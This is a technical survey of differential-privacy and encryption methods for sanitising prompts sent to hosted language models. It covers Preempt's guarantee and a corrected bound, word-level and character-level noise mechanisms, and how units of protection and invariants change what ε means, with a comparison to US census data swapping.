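Denis (2025), in *HCTR2-FP and HCTR3-FP*, attributes the withdrawal of FF3-1 to successful attacks. The telecoms company Ericsson called FF3 broken in its *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025) and asked NIST to hold a competition for new ciphers, since NIST now approves only one of this type. NIST published its second draft in February 2025, two months before the full version of the Preempt paper. In that paper, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues claim that their cipher meets the strictest security standard, under which nobody can tell it from a random shuffle. They cannot claim that for FF3. Their design does not depend on FF3, so a developer could use FF1 instead, but would have to check that a list of a million possible names is large enough for it. Some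 sets of values are too small for any such cipher. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the world's 195 countries as an example and leave open how to handle them.

### Noise for ages and amounts

Ages, salaries and similar quantities get the metric differential privacy noise described earlier, which favours values close to the true one. In the tests, ages could take any whole value from 10 to 99, at ε = 1 per year. If the true age is 47, the device reports the age i with probability

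P(i) = e^(−ε·|47 − i|/2) / Σ e^(−ε·|47 − j|/2),

where the sum runs over all ages j from 10 to 99. At ε = 1, the true age has weight 1, the ages 46 and 48 have weight 0.61 each, 45 and 49 have 0.37, and so on. The weights add up to about 4.08. The device therefore reports 47 about 24% of the time, and 46 or 48 about 15% of the time each. It reports an age within five years of the true one about 94% of the time.

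Rounding ages instead of adding noise would not give a differential privacy guarantee. If the device rounded every age down to the decade, Maria's 47 would become 40, and the provider could not tell 47 from 41. But it could always tell 49 from 50, so the privacy loss for that pair would be infinite. The noise can turn any true age into any reported age, so no pair has an infinite loss. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject a method similar to rounding, in which the device sets the last digits of a number to zero, because its protection is hard to quantify and such methods have often failed under attack.

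For sums of money, the protection depends heavily on the unit to which ε applies. Slides from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' NDSS talk show a salary of $80,000 replaced by one between about $77,000 and $83,000. If ε = 1 applies per thousand dollars, the reported salary falls in that range about 83% of the time. If it applies per dollar, the reported salary is almost always within $12 of the true one, so the noise hides practically nothing.

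When a prompt contains several such numbers, Preempt divides ε equally among them, so that the total privacy loss stays within the budget. This wastes part of the budget when the numbers depend on each other. Suppose the letter states that Maria is 47 and was born in 1979. By default, each number gets ε/2, and the provider might read that she is 44 and was born in 1977. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the user add a helper string, a note describing how the numbers are related. The device can then use the whole ε on the age, obtain 45, say, and calculate the birth year from it. By the post-processing rule, this calculation adds no privacy loss.

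In an example from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a prompt gives a monthly salary of $5,000, an annual salary of $60,000, deductions of $10,000 and a taxable income of $50,000. The device adds noise only to the monthly salary and the deductions, which become $5,200 and $9,800, and derives an annual salary of $62,400 and a taxable income of $52,600. Each noisy number gets half the budget instead of a quarter, and the four figures remain consistent. In the prototype, the user has to write the helper string, although the researchers suggest that a small local model could work out the dependencies. They have not solved the same problem for words. If a prompt contains "Paris is the capital of France", the replacements should be a capital and its country, and a cipher that shuffles each term separately cannot ensure that.

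### The published theorem and a corrected bound

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state the guarantee for the whole system as a limit on the adversary's advantage in the game:

Adv ≤ e^(l·ε) + negl(κ).

Here l is the largest difference between two corresponding ages or amounts in the two prompts, and negl(κ) is the adversary's tiny chance of breaking a cipher with security parameter κ. Since l and ε are never negative, e^(l·ε) is at least 1, while an advantage is at most 1 by definition. The printed bound therefore holds for every system, including one that sends all prompts unaltered.

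The mistake is in the proof, which the April 2025 version gives in full. The proof applies the privacy inequality to the probability that the adversary guesses right, but the inequality only relates the probabilities of the same answer when the device sends the first prompt and when it sends the second. The right answer differs between those two cases. An adversary who always answers "first prompt" is always right in the first case and never in the second, whatever the noise. The proof then replaces a remaining probability with 1, which gives an upper bound above 1 on the probability of a right guess.

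The correct bound takes only a few lines. Let a be the probability that the adversary answers "first prompt" when the device sent the first, and b the probability of the same answer when it sent the second. The advantage is then a − b. With x = l·ε, the noise ensures that

a ≤ e^x · b and 1 − b ≤ e^x · (1 − a).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + (a − b) ≤ e^x · (1 − (a − b)), and therefore

Adv ≤ (e^x − 1)/(e^x + 1).

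This limit applies to the noisy numbers, and the cipher adds a negligible term, provided that the leakage function includes repeated terms. The limit also covers prompts with several ages or amounts, because Preempt divides ε among them. Expressed as the share of right guesses, the limit is e^x/(1 + e^x). *Synthesizing Probabilistic Saturating Counters with Differentially Private Formal Guarantees* (2026), a paper on attacks against processors, contains the same expression but calls it the adversary's "inference advantage", which is easy to confuse with the share of right guesses.

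The table compares the printed limit with the corrected one at ε = 1 per year. The last two columns show how well the best possible adversary does against the mechanism for ages around 47.

| Difference in age | Printed limit on advantage | Corrected limit | Best possible advantage | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 5 years | 148 | 0.987 | 0.72 | 86% |
| 10 years | 22,026 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 96% |

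The mechanism loses less privacy than its guarantee allows because of the factor 1/2 in the exponent. That factor allows for differences in the sum of the weights between two true ages, which occur near the ends of the range. For true ages around 47, the sums are practically equal, so the privacy loss is only about half the guaranteed limit.

With either set of figures, the provider remains fairly unsure whether Maria is 47 or 48 but can tell 47 from 57 almost every time, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues intend. A user who wants to hide larger differences has to accept more noise, and they advise dividing the desired ε by the largest difference the user wants to protect. Someone who wants ε = 1 for ages up to five years apart would set 0.2 per year. The device would then report the true age about one time in twenty, and more than half the time the reported age would be off by more than five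 years. For the entire range from 10 to 99, a setting of 1 per year amounts to ordinary local differential privacy at ε = 89, which is practically no protection.

The April 2025 version, the conference paper and the slides all contain the same bound, and no correction had appeared by the NDSS talk in February 2026. The error affects the statement of the guarantee, but not the system. The proof that the noise satisfies metric differential privacy is sound, and anyone who relies on Preempt can use the corrected formula instead of the published bound.

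### Tests of the answers

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested on four tasks whether models still answer sanitised prompts well. They mostly used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3 8B, which are now several generations old. Newer models may cope better with odd replacements, so the figures are a poor guide to how much answer quality a user would lose today.

The translation tests used sets of 50 English sentences with reference translations into German and French, each sentence containing one or two names, ages or sums of money. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how much a translation overlaps with the reference. With GPT-4o, sanitising the names lowered the German score from 0.287 to 0.278, and sanitising the sums of money lowered it from 0.217 to 0.200. With Gemini 1.5, some scores rose, for instance from 0.245 to 0.274 for sums of money, so chance variation seems to be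 about as large as the effect of sanitising.

Two choices made these results look better than they would be in use. For names and sums of money, the researchers restored the originals from a lookup table, whereas Preempt would first have to find the stand-ins in the translation. That can be hard because encryption can turn "6.07" into "7728491.89", which their detector struggled to recognise as money. They also left out sentences in which the detector had missed something when they tested two ordinary open models, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, as detectors. Even so, GPT-4o's score for French sentences with names fell from 0.432 to 0.365 with Llama-3 as the detector; it was 0.419 with their own specially trained detector.

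The retrieval tests used short texts that GPT-4 had written. In 20 cases, the model had to read about someone's finances and say, for example, which credit card had the higher balance. In 30 others, it had to find a single fact about a customer's order. It answered all 50 correctly after sanitising, but 20 correct answers out of 20 on the finance questions are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

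A longer test used NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about the plots of books and films. The summaries averaged 534 words, and Preempt encrypted the characters' names. The researchers scored how close in meaning the answers based on the sanitised text were to those based on the original. GPT-4o scored 0.934, Gemini 1.5 0.849 and Llama-3 0.839. An answer to an unrelated question scores about 0.15, and GPT-4o's answers scored 0.523 without the real names restored. Papillon, a competing system in which a local model rewrites the query without the personal details, scored 0.854 with GPT-4o. Names are probably the easiest case for Preempt, because changing them doesn't change the plot.

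Numbers are harder. ConvFinQA consists of company reports with tables of yearly figures and a series of questions that require calculation. Preempt added noise to all numbers except the years, and GPT-4o answered the questions. The researchers measured the relative error, which is the difference between an answer and the correct one, divided by the correct one. They forgave errors of sign or order of magnitude if the answer was otherwise within 10%. The table shows the median error and the corrected limit on the adversary's advantage.

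| ε | Median relative error | Limit on advantage, amounts one unit apart | Limit on advantage, amounts ten units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.24 | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.46 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.76 | practically 1 |

With the original numbers, the median error was zero. At ε = 2, half the answers were within 2.4% of the truth, which is good enough for many purposes, but the guarantee then protects only very small differences. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee is meaningful for differences of several units, but half the answers were off by 40% or more. The noise hardly mattered where the model itself made large mistakes. A quarter of the answers on the original reports were wrong by a factor of more than 12, which was worse than after any amount of noise. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noise may prevent extreme answers, but a few badly misread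 questions could produce the same pattern.

They also tested their assumption that the format of encrypted terms matters by having GPT-4 answer 31 questions about facts in a text. With format-preserving encryption, the model answered all 31 correctly. Accuracy fell to 71% when the device replaced the terms with the random-looking output of ordinary encryption, and to 77% when it used random strings of the wrong length, such as eight digits for a five-digit postcode. For GPT-4, at least, this supports using realistic stand-ins. Some prompts, though, depend on the value itself. If a user asks about a product by its code, a different code would point the model to another product, so the user has to tell Preempt to leave the code alone.

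### Terms the detector misses

The theorem assumes that the detector makes no mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call their guarantee "orthogonal" to detection and defend this by analogy with cryptographic proofs, which often assume that one component works perfectly to examine the rest. They expect better detectors to improve Preempt without any change to its design.

The conference paper adds a theorem for detectors that miss a certain share of the sensitive terms. It counts the missed terms as leakage and keeps them the same in both prompts of the game, so the same bound follows as before. With the corrected formula in place of the printed one, the theorem is valid, and it is useful because it shows that a missed name does not weaken the protection of the names the detector catches. It does not protect the missed name itself. If the detector finds Keller but misses Adomite, the game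 rejects any pair of prompts that differ in the name Adomite.

In their talk slides, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that detector failures affect utility, not the soundness of the sanitising. This is defensible in the cryptographic sense of soundness, but a name that gets through is still a privacy failure for the person it belongs to. In the April 2025 version they are more candid, warning that ignoring such limits could give users a false sense of safety.

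In their translation test, Gemma-2 missed 4.8% of the distinct sensitive terms, Llama-3 missed 15.4%, and their specially trained detector missed 4%. In a separate test on data similar to its training material, the detector had an F1 score of 1.00 for names in all three languages. F1 combines the share of terms found with the share of marked terms that are correct. For English names, GPT-4.1 scored 0.84 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.79. These scores were lower partly because general models tend to mark company names and e-mail addresses as well.

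On the NarrativeQA summaries, Preempt found the names of only 92% of the characters, compared with near-perfect scores on familiar data. The detectors missed unusual names such as "Co-tan" and often the second of two names in a row. Each summary had about eight characters, so if the misses were independent, about half the summaries would have reached the provider with at least one real name in them.

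### Sensitive content outside the marked terms

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly exclude anything the provider can learn from the rest of the text. They give the example "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage", which is sensitive as a whole even though no single word in it is. They leave such cases to future work, because whether a disclosure does harm depends on who is involved and what the recipient already knows.

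They give two reasons for starting with individual terms. A thief can use a card number without any context, so it poses the most immediate risk. In many business documents, such as the financial tables in their tests, the confidential information consists of separate names and figures. Both points are fair. If a user asks a model to match card payments to customers, a guarantee for the replaced terms covers most of what the user needs to hide.

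In the letter about Maria Keller, by contrast, the provider still reads that the manager of the Ulm plant has Huntington's disease, even if the detector makes no mistakes and Preempt hides her name and blurs her age. The provider may need only a web search to find out who the manager is.

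## The case for randomising every word or character

A guarantee limited to marked terms leaves Maria Keller's diagnosis in the prompt and depends on a detector that may miss her name. Other researchers try to avoid both problems by randomly replacing words or characters throughout the text. Their tools don't first decide which ones are sensitive, so in principle they need no detector. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) notes that developers have to state which unit of text their guarantee covers. Most of these tools protect single words.

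### Choosing a replacement word

The usual way to pick a replacement is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It draws one item at random from a list and favours items with a high score. For text, the score u(x, y) expresses how close the candidate y is in meaning to the original word x. Researchers calculate it from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The device sends y with a probability proportional to

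e^(ε·u(x, y) / (2Δu)),

where Δu is the most that any candidate's score can change when the original word changes. With scores between 0 and 1, Δu is at most 1.

Suppose the list contains only four illnesses: Huntington's, Parkinson's, epilepsy and influenza. Every word scores 1 against itself. Against Huntington's, Parkinson's scores 0.8, epilepsy 0.5 and influenza 0. Against influenza, epilepsy scores 0.5, Parkinson's 0.2 and Huntington's 0. At ε = 2, the device behaves as follows.

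| Word sent | If the true word is Huntington's | If the true word is influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Huntington's | 36% | 15% |
| Parkinson's | 29% | 19% |
| epilepsy | 22% | 25% |
| influenza | 13% | 41% |

The largest ratio is in the last row, where the output is 3.1 times as likely under one true word as under the other. That is a privacy loss of 1.1, within the limit of 2. The limit holds for any scores, because changing the true word can multiply a candidate's weight by at most e^(ε/2) and shrink the sum of all the weights by at most the same factor. The candidate's probability therefore grows by at most e^ε. Preempt's noise for ages has the same form, with the distance in years in place of the score.

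This proof assumes that the same list is used for both true words. Most of the disagreement about these tools is about which words go on that list.

### From the whole vocabulary to twenty candidates

*Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) presents SanText, a system that can replace any word with any other in the vocabulary, though closer words are more likely. SanText satisfies metric differential privacy, with distance measured between the words' embeddings. Because every word can produce every output, the guarantee covers every pair of words. On this point, SanText has the soundest guarantee of the word-level tools.

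The drawback is that thousands of unrelated words each have a small chance of being drawn, so the chance of drawing one of them is large. Yue and colleagues tested the effect by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and the original reviews gave 93%. Sanitised reviews gave 51% at ε = 1 and 84% at ε = 3, even though the classifier had been trained on sanitised text. With a different set of embeddings, SanText needed ε = 16 to reach 87%, because the distances were on another scale. At ε = 15 with those embeddings, the typical word stayed unchanged about 60% of the time.

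To improve these results, Yue and colleagues added SanText+, a version that treats the rarest 90% of the vocabulary as sensitive. In their tests, it left a common word alone 70% of the time and otherwise replaced it with a rare one. Accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 51% to 78%. However, a common word in the output can now only have come from itself, so the provider knows that it is genuine. SanText+ in effect uses word frequency to detect sensitive words. Yue and colleagues note that in text from breast-cancer patients, "breast cancer" would count as non-sensitive, and mention this as an advantage.

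Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, made the list of possible replacements much shorter. Their system, CusText, picks a word and groups it with the words closest to it in meaning, typically forming a group of 20. It then removes the group from the vocabulary and repeats until no words remain. Each word can only be replaced by a member of its own group. A version called CusText+ also leaves stopwords such as "the" and "of" unchanged.

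Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, considered SanText's list of candidate replacements too long and CusText's too short. In their mechanism, RanText, the user's device draws a random list length for each word and then picks a replacement from the list. They accepted that the hosted model's answer to the altered text would be partly wrong, so they added a repair step on the device. In their example, "Sam lives in downtown Boston" becomes "Lin living at city Barcelona" at ε = 2, and the hosted model continues with cafes and beaches. At ε = 10 it becomes "Ben lives at urban Boston", and the model continues with historic landmarks. A small local model, which can see the original prompt, then writes its own version using whatever fits from the continuation.

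Tong and colleagues report that their method, at ε = 3 and with a 3.89 GB local model, produces text about as good as GPT-4's on three automatic measures. It adds noise only to the document and sends the writing instruction to the provider unchanged. For the letter about Maria Keller, the provider would still read "Draft a letter asking for shorter hours."

### Outputs that only some words can produce

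The support of an input is the set of outputs that a mechanism can produce from it. If two inputs have different supports, the privacy loss between them is infinite, as with the fixed table of stand-ins. Shortening the list of candidates causes the same problem.

CusText draws each word's replacement from the word's own group, and the groups are public, so the sanitised word always reveals which group the original came from. Suppose one group of 20 words contains Huntington's, Parkinson's and other neurological illnesses, while influenza is in a group of infections. A provider that reads "Parkinson's" cannot tell which of the 20 words the user typed, but it knows for certain that the word was not "influenza". Chen and colleagues mention vocabularies of over 80,000 words, which would make about 4,000 groups of that size.

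Chen and colleagues avoid contradicting the definition by treating two words as neighbours only if they share an output set. Their proof is correct within each group of such words. The group then has the same role as the leakage function in Preempt.

RanText is harder to judge because Tong and colleagues draw the length of the list using Laplace noise, which has no upper limit. In principle, any word can end up on any list, so no output is strictly impossible. A bound for all pairs of words would have to account for how rarely a distant word gets onto the list. Tong and colleagues instead redefine the set of inputs as the random list itself, so their ε compares only words on the same list.

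The table shows what each guarantee compares, including two systems from 2026 that the following sections describe.

| Method | Inputs the guarantee compares | Information that gets through exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SanText | any two words, with a loss that grows with distance | number of words |
| SanText+ | any two words, but only for outputs on the rare-word list | common words that appear in the output |
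| CusText | two words in the same group | the group |
| CusText+ | two words in the same group | the group and all stopwords |
| InferDPT | two words on the same random list | the writing instruction |
| Rap-LI | two words with the same candidate set | stopwords and punctuation |
| Character-level noise | two characters, or two words of equal length | word lengths |

Two of these systems can therefore both claim ε = 1 while protecting very different things. Experiments that measure privacy loss have the same weakness. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026), which runs such experiments on text-rewriting tools, warns that testers who ignore the choice of comparison texts may underestimate how well a realistic observer can tell inputs apart.

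Researchers now use SanText, CusText and RanText mainly as baselines. In *SharedRequest*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on business exam questions. Its F1 score was 0.90 without any protection, but at ε = 1 it fell to 0.47 with CusText and 0.39 with RanText. *DYNTEXT* keeps random replacement but builds the list of candidates for each sensitive word from the word's meaning, because a fixed list makes attacks easier or distorts the text.

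Mai and colleagues gave up altering the user's prompt. Users mark their private details, and an intermediary collects prompts that contain the same general question, adds decoys with other plausible details and sends the shuffled set to the provider. The score was 0.85, with the prompts simplified to reduce costs. The method protects only the details that users have marked, and only if the intermediary does not cooperate with the provider. The guarantee, which Mai and colleagues call a relaxation of differential privacy, compares batches that differ in one prompt's private details.

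### Different budgets for different words

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference*, keep the word-level noise but object to using the same ε for every word. If each of h sensitive terms in a prompt stays unchanged with probability p, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^h.

If a prompt contains ten sensitive terms and each independently has probability p of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 40% at p = 5% and 65% at p = 10%. To make such leaks rare, p must be tiny, but if every word gets the same ε, the ordinary words then disappear too and the prompt becomes useless.

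Their system, Rap-LI, therefore sorts words by risk. A named-entity recogniser marks names and other personal information as high risk. Stopwords, punctuation and word endings count as low risk, and everything else as medium. The user can change these labels. High-risk words get a small ε, medium-risk words get a larger one, and low-risk words get an unlimited budget (ε = ∞) and stay unchanged. Rap-LI thus depends on a detector again, but less than a tool that only replaces marked terms. A name the detector misses becomes a medium-risk word and usually still gets noise. In summarising tasks, however, Liu and colleagues add noise to medium-risk words only 30% of the time, so a missed name would reach the provider unchanged in at least 70% of cases.

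Liu and colleagues report that CusText+, an older system, left 71.74% of the personal information readable at ε = 0.1 in a set of 4,119 synthetic medical, legal and travel documents. They present this as a weakness of uniform budgets, but the budget cannot explain it, because with 20 candidates and ε = 0.1 a word stays unchanged only about 5% of the time. The cause, which they also report, is that CusText+ splits text at spaces and leaves words it doesn't know unchanged. A name after a line break stays attached to the line-break characters, so it matches no entry in the vocabulary. One of the two versions of Rap-LI also leaves unknown words unchanged, and an unusual surname such as Adomite could well be among them.

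The figure also counts only the personal information that the detector finds. On news articles, Liu and colleagues measured a leakage of 16.2% for their own system with the smallest budget set to 0.1, and 12.4% with it set to 8. The weaker guarantee leaked less because Rap-LI reverses the scores for high-risk words, so the candidates least similar to a name become the most likely replacements, and a larger ε strengthens this preference. The name then appears less often, but this does not mean the privacy loss is smaller, because a provider that knows the rule can work backwards from the unlikely word to the names that would produce it.

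Liu and colleagues prove that if two words share a candidate set and have budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the loss is at most (ε₁ + ε₂)/2. The proof is correct, but it hardly ever applies to the published algorithm, which gives each word its own list of nearest neighbours. The list's length also depends on the budget, with 120 candidates at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 8, so two words with clearly different budgets cannot share a candidate set. Even with equal budgets, two words share a set only if their nearest neighbours are exactly the same. For most pairs, some outputs are possible for only one of the two words.

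A second theorem covers whole prompts. If two prompts are equally long, have identical low-risk words and differ in d words, the privacy loss between them is at most d times the prompt's overall budget. Requiring identical low-risk words lets Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of unlimited budgets, because neighbouring prompts never differ in those words. The leakage function in Preempt's security game serves the same purpose, though here the part left out is mostly grammar.

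Two details of this theorem need correction. Liu and colleagues define the overall budget as the average over all words in the prompt, which is infinite if the prompt contains even one low-risk word, such as "the". They report averages between 3.64 and 8, so they must have left the low-risk words out. The proof also assumes that changing one word doesn't affect the noise on the others. But Rap-LI caps every word's budget at the average, so replacing a high-risk word with a medium-risk one raises the cap and can change the noise on the rest of the prompt. A fixed cap, chosen before the device sees the prompt, would solve the second problem.

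### Noise on single characters

Batan Arachchige and colleagues use no vocabulary or candidate list. Their method applies randomised response to each character separately and can turn any of the 94 printable characters into any other. Every word can therefore become any string of the same length, which removes the support problem among words of equal length. Spaces stay in place, so the provider still sees how long each word is and can tell "Maria" from "Tobias".

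The method needs no detector. The researchers ask the hosted model to correct the text before carrying out the task, and they expect this to restore ordinary words but leave most names uncertain. A model can easily read "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" as "Please call a doctor", because few other words would fit. If a name arrives as "Ch%r$y", it could be Cherry, Charly or Sherry, and the rest of the sentence rarely shows which.

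At ε = 6, a character stays unchanged with probability e^6/(93 + e^6) = 0.81. An eight-letter word such as "diabetes" therefore stays unchanged with probability 0.81^8 = 0.19, and on average one or two of its letters are wrong. By composition, the formal privacy loss for the word is 8 × 6 = 48. A word-level ε of 48 gives no useful guarantee in the worst case, because an adversary who initially gave the true word a one-in-a-million chance could be practically certain of it after seeing the output.

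Batan Arachchige and colleagues accept this. They argue that the guarantee is weak only where the characters are related to each other, as they are in common words, and compare this to a family of ten in which either everyone has a disease or nobody does. If each member gives a randomised answer, the ten answers together reveal the truth. They want common words to be recoverable in this way, since it keeps the prompt usable. In a random string, the characters give no clues about each other, and the best an adversary can do at ε = 6 is to assume that no character has been changed.

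The protection for names therefore rests on an experiment that measured how often a model recovers each kind of word. The data were 1,304 medical records of 296 patients from the i2b2 collection, in which annotators had marked names, places and numbers, and 10,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on the medical records, next to the figures for an eight-letter word.

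| ε per character | Formal loss, eight letters | Eight-letter word arrives whole | Ordinary words recovered | Sensitive words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.04% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 40 | 2% | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 44 | 8% | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 48 | 19% | 83% | 34% |
| 6.5 | 52 | 35% | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | 64 | 78% | 95% | 85% |

The gap between the last two columns is widest around ε = 5.5. The model recovered sensitive words about as often as it would recover random strings of the same length. Asking it to correct the text a second time raised the share of sensitive words recovered only from 33.9% to 34.8% at ε = 6. It recovered full names less often than single names, and streets less often than cities. But the useful range of ε is narrow, since moving from 6 to 6.5 nearly doubles the share of sensitive words recovered.

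To measure usefulness, the researchers had the model summarise the original and the noisy text, then measured how similar the two summaries' embeddings were. At ε = 5.5, GPT-4o mini's summaries reached about 80% similarity on both collections, with 20% to 25% of sensitive words recovered overall. Llama-3.1 8B reached about 75% at ε = 6, with about 30% recovered. The researchers recommend these values of ε. At similar levels of protection, character-level noise preserved the summaries better than an older word-level method. The detector Presidio, which leaves most of the text untouched, also gave good summaries, but it has no setting that users can adjust.

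The recommended settings look less safe under Liu and colleagues' formula. The average medical record contained about 22 identifiers. If the model has an 18% chance of recovering each one, it would recover at least one in about 99% of records. The average Enron e-mail contained eight, and at a recovery rate of 20% to 25%, between 83% and 90% of e-mails would reveal at least one. These figures are rough because recoveries within one text are not independent. For example, if a name occurs five times, the provider can compare five noisy copies of it.

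The recovery rates also understate what a provider can learn, because only exact matches count. If the model restores "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", the name counts as protected. The model also has no outside information. If "Keller" arrives as "KeQler" and the provider has a list of the company's managers, each letter that matches a name on the list makes that name e^6, or about 400, times likelier than one without the match. Five letters match Keller and none match Brandt, so Keller is about ten trillion times likelier. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary with a staff or patient list could guess and check in this way, but they exclude this attack from their threat model. Reconstruction also threatens word-level noise, which Meisenbacher and colleagues attack with language models.

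The method protects rare words, which are not always the sensitive ones. In the letter about Maria Keller, "Huntington's disease" follows "has just been diagnosed with", and few other phrases of that length would fit. The hosted model can probably restore the diagnosis even if two or three letters are wrong, and the method relies on the model to restore such phrases.

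## Which prompts count as neighbours, and how the loss adds up

An ε limits how well the provider can tell two inputs apart, so its meaning depends on which pairs of inputs the guarantee covers. The guarantees of the tools described so far cover pairs of characters, pairs of words, or pairs of prompts that differ only in the marked terms, so a user cannot rank the tools by ε. According to *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025), a claim of differential privacy must specify who is eligible for protection, where the protection extends, what its granularity is, how the definition measures a change in the output, and how much change it allows. ε gives only the last of these. For prompts, researchers disagree mainly about the granularity and about where the protection extends.

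### From one word to a person's whole history

The unit of protection is whatever may differ between two neighbours. If a tool randomises every word at ε = 3, then by the composition rule a text of n words has a total ε of 3n, as Meisenbacher and colleagues point out. The letter about Maria Keller has 22 words. The table assumes that a conversation contains ten messages of that length and a history contains 1,000.

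| Unit | Claim a guarantee for this unit would support | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| One term | The provider cannot be sure which word stood in this place, even if it knows all the others. | 3 |
| One prompt | The provider cannot be sure what this letter was about. | 66 |
| One conversation | The provider cannot be sure what the user was working on. | 660 |
| One person's history | The provider cannot be sure whether the user ever wrote about Keller. | 66,000 |

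At ε = 3, a provider that thought there was a 1% chance the name was Keller can raise that to at most 17% from that one word. At ε = 66, its odds could grow by a factor of more than 10^28, so only the claim in the first row meaningfully limits what the provider can infer. That claim holds for text of any length, because changing one word affects only one of the random draws. But it assumes that the provider learns nothing about the word from the rest of the text.

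Keeping the whole letter at ε = 3 would leave about 0.14 per word, at which the device picks replacements almost at random. Meisenbacher and colleagues fix the budget per document in their tests. They criticise an earlier test for giving every word the same ε, which left long texts with weaker protection than short ones. They also note that replacing words one for one preserves a text's length, so even the guarantee of ε = 66 for the whole letter holds only among texts of 22 words.

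A developer can make ε smaller by choosing a smaller unit of protection. Bailie and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that protects single messages and advertises a small ε, although the same person may send many messages a day.

For prompts, it is also unclear whose history counts. Someone in the personnel office typed the letter, but the diagnosis is Maria's. Her name may also appear in prompts from her boss and the company doctor, and a budget kept on one employee's device does not count those. The 2020 US census had a similar problem. The Census Bureau fills gaps in its data by copying other people's records, and its guarantee protects records rather than people. The published total is ε = 126.78 with δ = 10^−10. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, calculate an ε of at least 364 for a person whose record the Bureau copied once.

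*AVEC* (2025) proposes a privacy budget for everything a user sends. An agent on the device assigns each query its own ε, answers easy queries locally without using any of the budget, and keeps the total under a fixed maximum. With a maximum of 10 and an ε of 3 per word, the budget would cover only the first three words of the Keller letter. The printed formula also multiplies ε by the query's sensitivity score, so more sensitive queries get less noise, the opposite of what a user would want.

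### Holding the rest of the prompt fixed

On the strict view, a tool that leaves any words unchanged has no finite ε. The usual way out is to treat those words as an invariant, meaning information that the mechanism releases exactly and that the guarantee leaves out. Let c(x) be the prompt x with each marked term blanked out and only its type left visible. If the tool marks the name, the age and the town, c(x) for the Keller letter begins "[NAME], [AGE], runs the [PLACE] plant and has just been diagnosed with Huntington's disease". The narrowed guarantee covers only pairs with c(x) = c(x′):

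Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d counts the terms that differ. The leakage function in Preempt's security game has the same role.

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, applied this idea to training language models. Their policy function marks each token of a training text, a word or part of one, as sensitive or not. Texts that read "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, while "Hello there" and "Hi there" are not, because they contain nothing private. They argue that private information is sparse, so adding noise to everything else is unnecessary.

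In one test, only the digits in Wikipedia articles counted as private, and they made up 2.8% of the tokens. Perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts new text, was 61 without protection, 306 with ordinary differentially private training and 160 with the selective method at almost the same ε of 4.9. In simulated customer-service dialogues, where 18.3% of the tokens were private, the advantage was smaller, with a perplexity of 10.4 for the selective method and 11.8 for ordinary differentially private training.

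In their proof, Shi and colleagues allow the non-sensitive parts of two neighbours to differ arbitrarily. Under that definition, a tool that sends non-sensitive words unchanged would fail, because the provider could use those words to tell the two prompts apart. For prompts, the definition has to require neighbours to have identical non-sensitive text.

Bailie and colleagues give the fullest defence of invariants. They point out that the original definition of differential privacy already has one, since it compares only databases with the same number of records. They argue that a privacy definition has to take some information as given, because no method can hide what people can learn elsewhere. They also prove that a mechanism can release c(x) exactly at ε = 0 if the guarantee compares only inputs with the same c(x). If it compares any inputs with different values of c(x), ε is infinite.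 A tool that leaves words unchanged can therefore have a finite ε only if its guarantee treats those words as an invariant.

### Data swapping in the US census

The closest precedent comes from official statistics. The Census Bureau protected households in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses mainly by data swapping. In 2010 it chose some households, reportedly 2% to 4%, and swapped the location of each with that of another household in the same state with the same number of adults and children. It then computed all its tables from the altered data.

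The Bureau later attacked its own 2010 tables by reconstructing individual records from them and linking these to outside data that contained names. It estimated that someone using this method could infer race and ethnicity for about 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy, although a real attacker could not have known which people these were. In 2018 the Bureau announced that it would replace swapping with a form of differential privacy. The main algorithm for 2020, called TopDown, adds noise to all the counts and then removes it from the state populations, which the constitution requires to be exact, and from the numbers of housing units and occupied group quarters, such as nursing homes, in each block.

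Bailie and colleagues asked whether swapping had been differentially private all along. They analysed a close relative of it, which selects each household with probability p and shuffles the locations of the selected households within groups, for example all two-person households in a state. They proved that this method satisfies the original definition subject to its invariants. For all but extreme values of p,

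ε = ln(b + 1) − ln(p/(1 − p)),

where b is the number of households in the largest group. With settings that resemble those of 2010, ε is between 18.29 and 19.

Bailie and colleagues reject comparing this figure with the 126.78 of 2020, which would make the abandoned method look safer. The figure for swapping leaves out every state and national statistic and the number of households of each size in every block, all of which the method publishes exactly. If any of these invariants had to be protected, ε would be infinite. The two figures also refer to different units, one to households and the other to persons.

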